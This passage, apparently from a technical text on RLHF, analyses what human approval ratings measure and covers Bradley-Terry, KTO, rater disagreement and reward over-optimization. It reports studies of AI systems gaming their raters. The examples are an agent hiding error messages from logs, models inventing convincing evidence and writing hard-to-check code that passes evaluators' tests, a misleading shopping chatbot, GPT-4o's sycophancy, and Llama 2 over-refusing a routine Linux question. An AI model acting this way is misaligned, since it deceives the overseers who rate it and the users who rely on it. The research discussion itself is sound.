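The annotators chose their reasons from a list based on free comments in a pilot study. Reasons for disliking a span included that it was one-sided, lacked depth or repeated something. Those faults depend on the rest of the answer, so deleting the marked words might not fix them.

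## What a human verdict on a finished text measures

A token's Q-value equals the probability that the rater will accept the finished text, given that token. This holds for any rater, including one who flips a coin. If raters accept texts for bad reasons, the Q-values can still be perfectly accurate, and training on them will produce more texts that are accepted for those reasons.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions behind RLHF. Four come from older theory: that human preferences exist, that people can measure them, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that reward maximisation has an optimal solution. Practice adds six presumptions. The first three are that finite data is enough, that shifts in preferences with time and context do no serious harm, and that choices between pairs are a suitable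 basis for human values. The other three are that one model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences, that the reward model contains no preferences except those in the collected data, and that training extracts everyone's preferences uniformly.

Some of these would undermine any training on human approval, while others matter mainly to someone who wants to read a score as the probability of acceptance.

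### Better, or good enough

Suppose a text's reward is the log-odds that a rater accepts it. The Bradley-Terry model then depends only on the odds of acceptance:

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{o(y)}{o(y)+o(y')},\qquad o(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

If one text is accepted at a rate of 0.9 and another at 0.8, their odds of acceptance are 9 and 4, so raters prefer the first 69% of the time. The same is true of texts accepted at rates of 0.2 and 0.1, whose odds are 1/4 and 1/9. Comparisons can't distinguish two good texts from two bad ones because they leave a reward model's zero level arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

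Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best penalised policy unchanged, so standard training doesn't require the scores' zero level. Calculating acceptance probabilities does. In the earlier example, the risky token leads to texts that score 4 or −1 with equal probability, and the steady token leads to texts that always score 1. If those scores are log-odds of acceptance, the Q-values are 0.63 for the risky token and 0.73 for the steady one. If the raters were stricter and every score were 3 points lower, the Q-values would be 0.37 and 0.12. The risky token would then have the higher Q-value, even though the raters would make the same choices between texts as before.

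In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds if the winner and loser of each pair are drawn independently for a given prompt. A text's score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are how often it appears among winners and among losers. If a developer makes pairs by matching accepted texts with rejected ones from the same policy, the score equals $\operatorname{logit}p(y)-\operatorname{logit}V^{\pi}(x)$, where $p(y)$ is the text's chance of being accepted and $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the policy's overall acceptance rate for the prompt. This is the whole-text version of the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for tokens. The only information missing from these comparisons is therefore $V^{\pi}(x)$, one number per prompt. When people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting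 it finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to those choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often, so the scores depend partly on which pairs the developer collected.

The obvious way to find the zero level is to ask raters for it. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every response on offer. They set the reward for rejecting everything at zero, so an annotator who sees $J$ responses picks response $i$ with probability

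$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{r_j}}$$

When a person judges a single response, the probability that they accept it is $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is the reward, so a positive reward means they are more likely than not to accept it. Their standard can vary with the prompt, since people tolerate flaws in a poem that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer.

A system that samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs such a threshold, or it may return the least bad of a poor set. In Rho and Lee's experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, these failures more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. A calibrated threshold reduced them by 70%. The formula is only approximate. It predicts that an annotator accepts a response with $r=0$ half the time, but accepts one of two identical copies of that response two thirds of the time. Rho and Lee acknowledge that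 similar alternatives require a richer model.

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, replaces comparisons with labels of desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In KTO this point is $z_0$, the average log-ratio over the policy's own texts:

$$u=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right)$$

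With equal weights, a desirable text contributes $\sigma(u)$ to the objective and an undesirable one contributes $\sigma(-u)$.

Even so, KTO doesn't learn acceptance probabilities. If raters accept a text with probability $p$, its expected contribution is

$$p\,\sigma(u)+(1-p)\,\sigma(-u)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,\sigma(u)$$

For any $p$ above 0.5, this increases with $u$, so training keeps raising $u$ whether $p$ is 0.51 or 0.99. The usual classifier loss, $-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$, is instead lowest where $\sigma(u)=p$, so it could in principle recover acceptance probabilities. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this loss in a variant of KTO, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. One reason may be that standard KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, some of which are mislabelled.

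Later work has nevertheless returned to classification. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes binary classifier optimization (BCO), which uses yes-or-no labels to recover the same ordering of responses as DPO. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), BCO also sets the reference point with less bias than KTO, which estimates it from mismatched examples in a batch and keeps it at or above zero.

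KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points in the same GSM8K test, and by 10 points when KTO was trained on only one text per prompt. But KTO's labels came from preference pairs, with each winner counted as desirable and each loser as undesirable, a conversion Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive. Even a pair of bad answers supplied one "desirable" text, so the result is only weak evidence about training on an absolute standard.

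Absolute quality seems to matter in practice. *AIR* (2025) used a language model to score responses from 0 to 9, then ran DPO on pairs with similar score gaps. Training on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 raised the average result over several benchmarks by 9.35 points compared with training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. DPO's loss never uses the scores, so the gain must come from the texts, perhaps because the model learns more from competent writing.

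### How much a verdict matters

Acceptance probabilities also don't measure how serious a fault is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that slightly improves the style on two others. The second wins more comparisons, although the first is far more useful. They prove that no algorithm trained only on comparisons can always find the model that people most prefer. Accept-or-reject verdicts have the same weakness, because a fix that turns certain rejection into certain acceptance raises the probability by 1, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or bad medical advice.

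Their remedy is to ask labelers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs of responses, and labelers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data used in the test, but the result does show that the amounts contain information missing from the choices. Models trained on the amounts also did better on Arena-Hard. However, the labelers never spent real money, and a price for the difference between two responses doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

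Rating how much better one response is than another can also make learning faster. If one text is 8 points better under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse text wins only about once in 3,000 comparisons, so estimating the gap from choices alone takes a huge number of comparisons. That number grows exponentially with the gap, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves that using the rated gap directly avoids this growth. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than binary ones.

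The lack of a zero level is therefore a problem for the acceptance framing, but a developer who trains on Bradley-Terry scores can mostly ignore it within a single prompt. The lack of information about importance affects any method that counts all verdicts equally, whether or not it uses Q-values.

### One probability for many raters

An acceptance probability of 0.6 could mean that 60% of raters always accept a text and 40% never do, or that every rater accepts it 60% of the time. Asking each rater twice, on separate occasions, would distinguish the two cases. Both verdicts would be positive for 60% of raters in the first case and 36% in the second.

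Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, also distinguish differences among people from variation within one person. A standard reward model averages over both, and they point out that the result may not match any person's preferences. They suggest modelling a distribution of rewards for each text.

When a different text would satisfy the minority, it matters whether users disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose 60% of users accept only a brief answer and 40% accept only a detailed one. A policy that can't tell users apart does best by always writing the brief answer, so 40% of users never get what they want. A policy that knew each user's taste could satisfy everyone. If the users were merely unsure, knowing who was asking wouldn't help.

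Under the Q-function framing, a developer can add information about the user to the state. The problem is averaging over people, which DPO, KTO and reward models all do by default.

Disagreement among raters is a bigger problem for comparisons than for acceptance, because each text still has a well-defined acceptance rate but majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three texts A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three texts the same score.

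Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can produce a policy that favours the minority's choice. If 60% of raters prefer text A to text B and $\beta=0.1$, this happens when the reference policy was more than about 58 times as likely to write B as A. DPO still assigns A the higher reward, but its penalty holds the policy near the reference, as intended, so this is hardly a fault in how DPO handles the raters.

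Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically agree with held-out human choices 60 to 75% of the time. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect model would agree with them only 70% of the time, so we can't tell from the figure alone how much of the shortfall comes from the model's errors and how much from the raters' disagreement.

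Developers can respond by writing guidelines and training raters to apply them consistently. Whitfill and Slocum go further and treat the preferences in their theory as the developer's own. The acceptance probability is then better defined, but it measures how well a text meets the developer's standard, which users may not share. Even one person's standard can change. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that preferences drift, that judging many examples in a row can change how people judge, and that the layout of the choices affects what they pick.

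### What the rater cannot see

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem of a rater who sees only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads.

Suppose the installation succeeds 70% of the time. An honest agent shows any errors, and a second agent always hides them. The user rejects any log that shows an error and accepts a clean one 90% of the time. The user therefore accepts the honest agent's work 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time and the second agent's 90% of the time, although both succeed equally often. The command that hides errors has the higher Q-value, which correctly predicts that the user is more likely to accept the result.

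Lang and colleagues show that RLHF in this setting maximises how good the behaviour looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of how good it is, $J$. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the outcome and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

If the trained policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, the rater's average overestimation minus average underestimation, $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$, must be larger for the trained policy. Either the rater overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less because the agent has sacrificed real performance to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. An agent that fills its log with needless detail is an example of overjustification.

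The gap disappears for an ideal rater who knows exactly which policy produced each log. This rater would accept every clean log from the honest agent and 70% of those from the other agent, so both would have an acceptance rate of 70%. But the verdict on the same clean log would then depend on which agent wrote it. The formula for the Q-value assumed that the verdict depends only on the prompt and the finished text, so the framing does need changing here. Lang and colleagues call this ideal rater unrealistic. They also consider modelling what the rater believes, which sometimes recovers the true objective and sometimes leaves it ambiguous.

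In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the problem with human evaluators. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences.

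| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before training, so laziness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors.

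When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. The same kind of training therefore worked with a better verdict, so the fault lay in the human approval rather than in treating it as a return. The evidence is limited because the models had about seven billion parameters, evaluators worked under tight time limits, and the programming reward was based on a program's two simplest tests, chosen to imitate how people check code. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

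Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activations. The method they adapted had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but their version did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

### Approval now and benefit later

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who worked on early RLHF at OpenAI, describes the basic strategy as training on how much people expect to like the consequences of a model's actions. His first reason to expect trouble is that "Evaluating consequences is hard". On this account a verdict is a forecast, as it is in the regret model, and a policy can raise its ratings by leading people to expect better consequences even if the consequences don't improve.

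In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues compared immediate feedback with feedback given in hindsight. In one setting, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a product. A misleading answer can please the customer at first and disappoint them after the purchase. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while making customers worse off. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a plausible simulated outcome before giving a rating. This produced advice that served customers better. They found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

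If raters accept a false "yes" about a product 90% of the time when they read it but 10% of the time after using the product, either acceptance rate can define a Q-value. The developer has to choose which one to train on. This problem affects DPO and KTO just as much as methods that estimate Q-values.

Rating with hindsight has its own drawbacks. Good advice sometimes turns out badly, so a single rating made after the outcome depends more on luck than an immediate one, and training needs to average over more outcomes. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and simulated ones can leave out real harms. Rewarding outcomes can also bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA prevents by relying on an overseer's forecast.

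Christiano accepts that simple RLHF may fail for such reasons but defends it as a first step. Many proposed improvements, such as having AI systems help people evaluate answers, still involve learning from expensive human judgments. He also argues that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers can then study, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

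### When the policy changes

Even a reward model that fits its raters well has been trained on very few of the possible texts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ texts of just ten tokens. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that many different functions can fit the rated examples perfectly and still score all other texts differently. Training then moves the policy towards whichever texts the fitted function happens to score highly.

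Selection alone can make those scores misleading. Suppose raters would accept each of 1,000 texts with probability 0.5, and a reward model estimates these probabilities with a typical error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the text with the highest estimate will have a predicted acceptance probability of about 0.82, although its true probability is 0.5. Training a policy to maximise the estimates favours texts that the reward model overrates, and a harder search finds larger errors. Rafailov and colleagues suspected this kind of over-optimization in their wide beam searches.

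In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters and training smaller reward models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

$$d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

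where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse by the standard that it was meant to satisfy.

Lambert and Calandra describe a wider mismatch, in which developers assume that a higher reward means better results in later evaluations, although nobody has proved this. They cite a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, because it confused this with killing a living creature.

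Fresh verdicts on the new policy's texts can correct errors in the reward model, and so can stopping early. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proposes rounding the reward model's scores. If texts are either acceptable or unacceptable, small score differences among acceptable texts are noise, and the policy shouldn't be trained on them. The paper grades a reward model on whether it separates texts that differ in quality and treats equally good ones alike. Under the paper's assumptions about noise, a rounded reward can reach the maximum grade of 1, while the raw reward never exceeds 5/6. The result requires the right threshold for each prompt, which ordinary comparisons don't provide.

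These are errors in the estimate of acceptance, and DPO is exposed to them too, even though it has no separate reward model. The identity would still give correct Q-values if people rated every new text, but those ratings wouldn't help when people themselves approve of the wrong thing.

OpenAI encountered that problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

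A thumbs-up is about as close as a commercial product comes to the accept-or-reject verdict in the identity, though only users who choose to click give one. Lang and colleagues had used the same buttons to illustrate partial observability, because people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, so the case is weaker evidence about them than a controlled experiment would be. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial had liked the new model.
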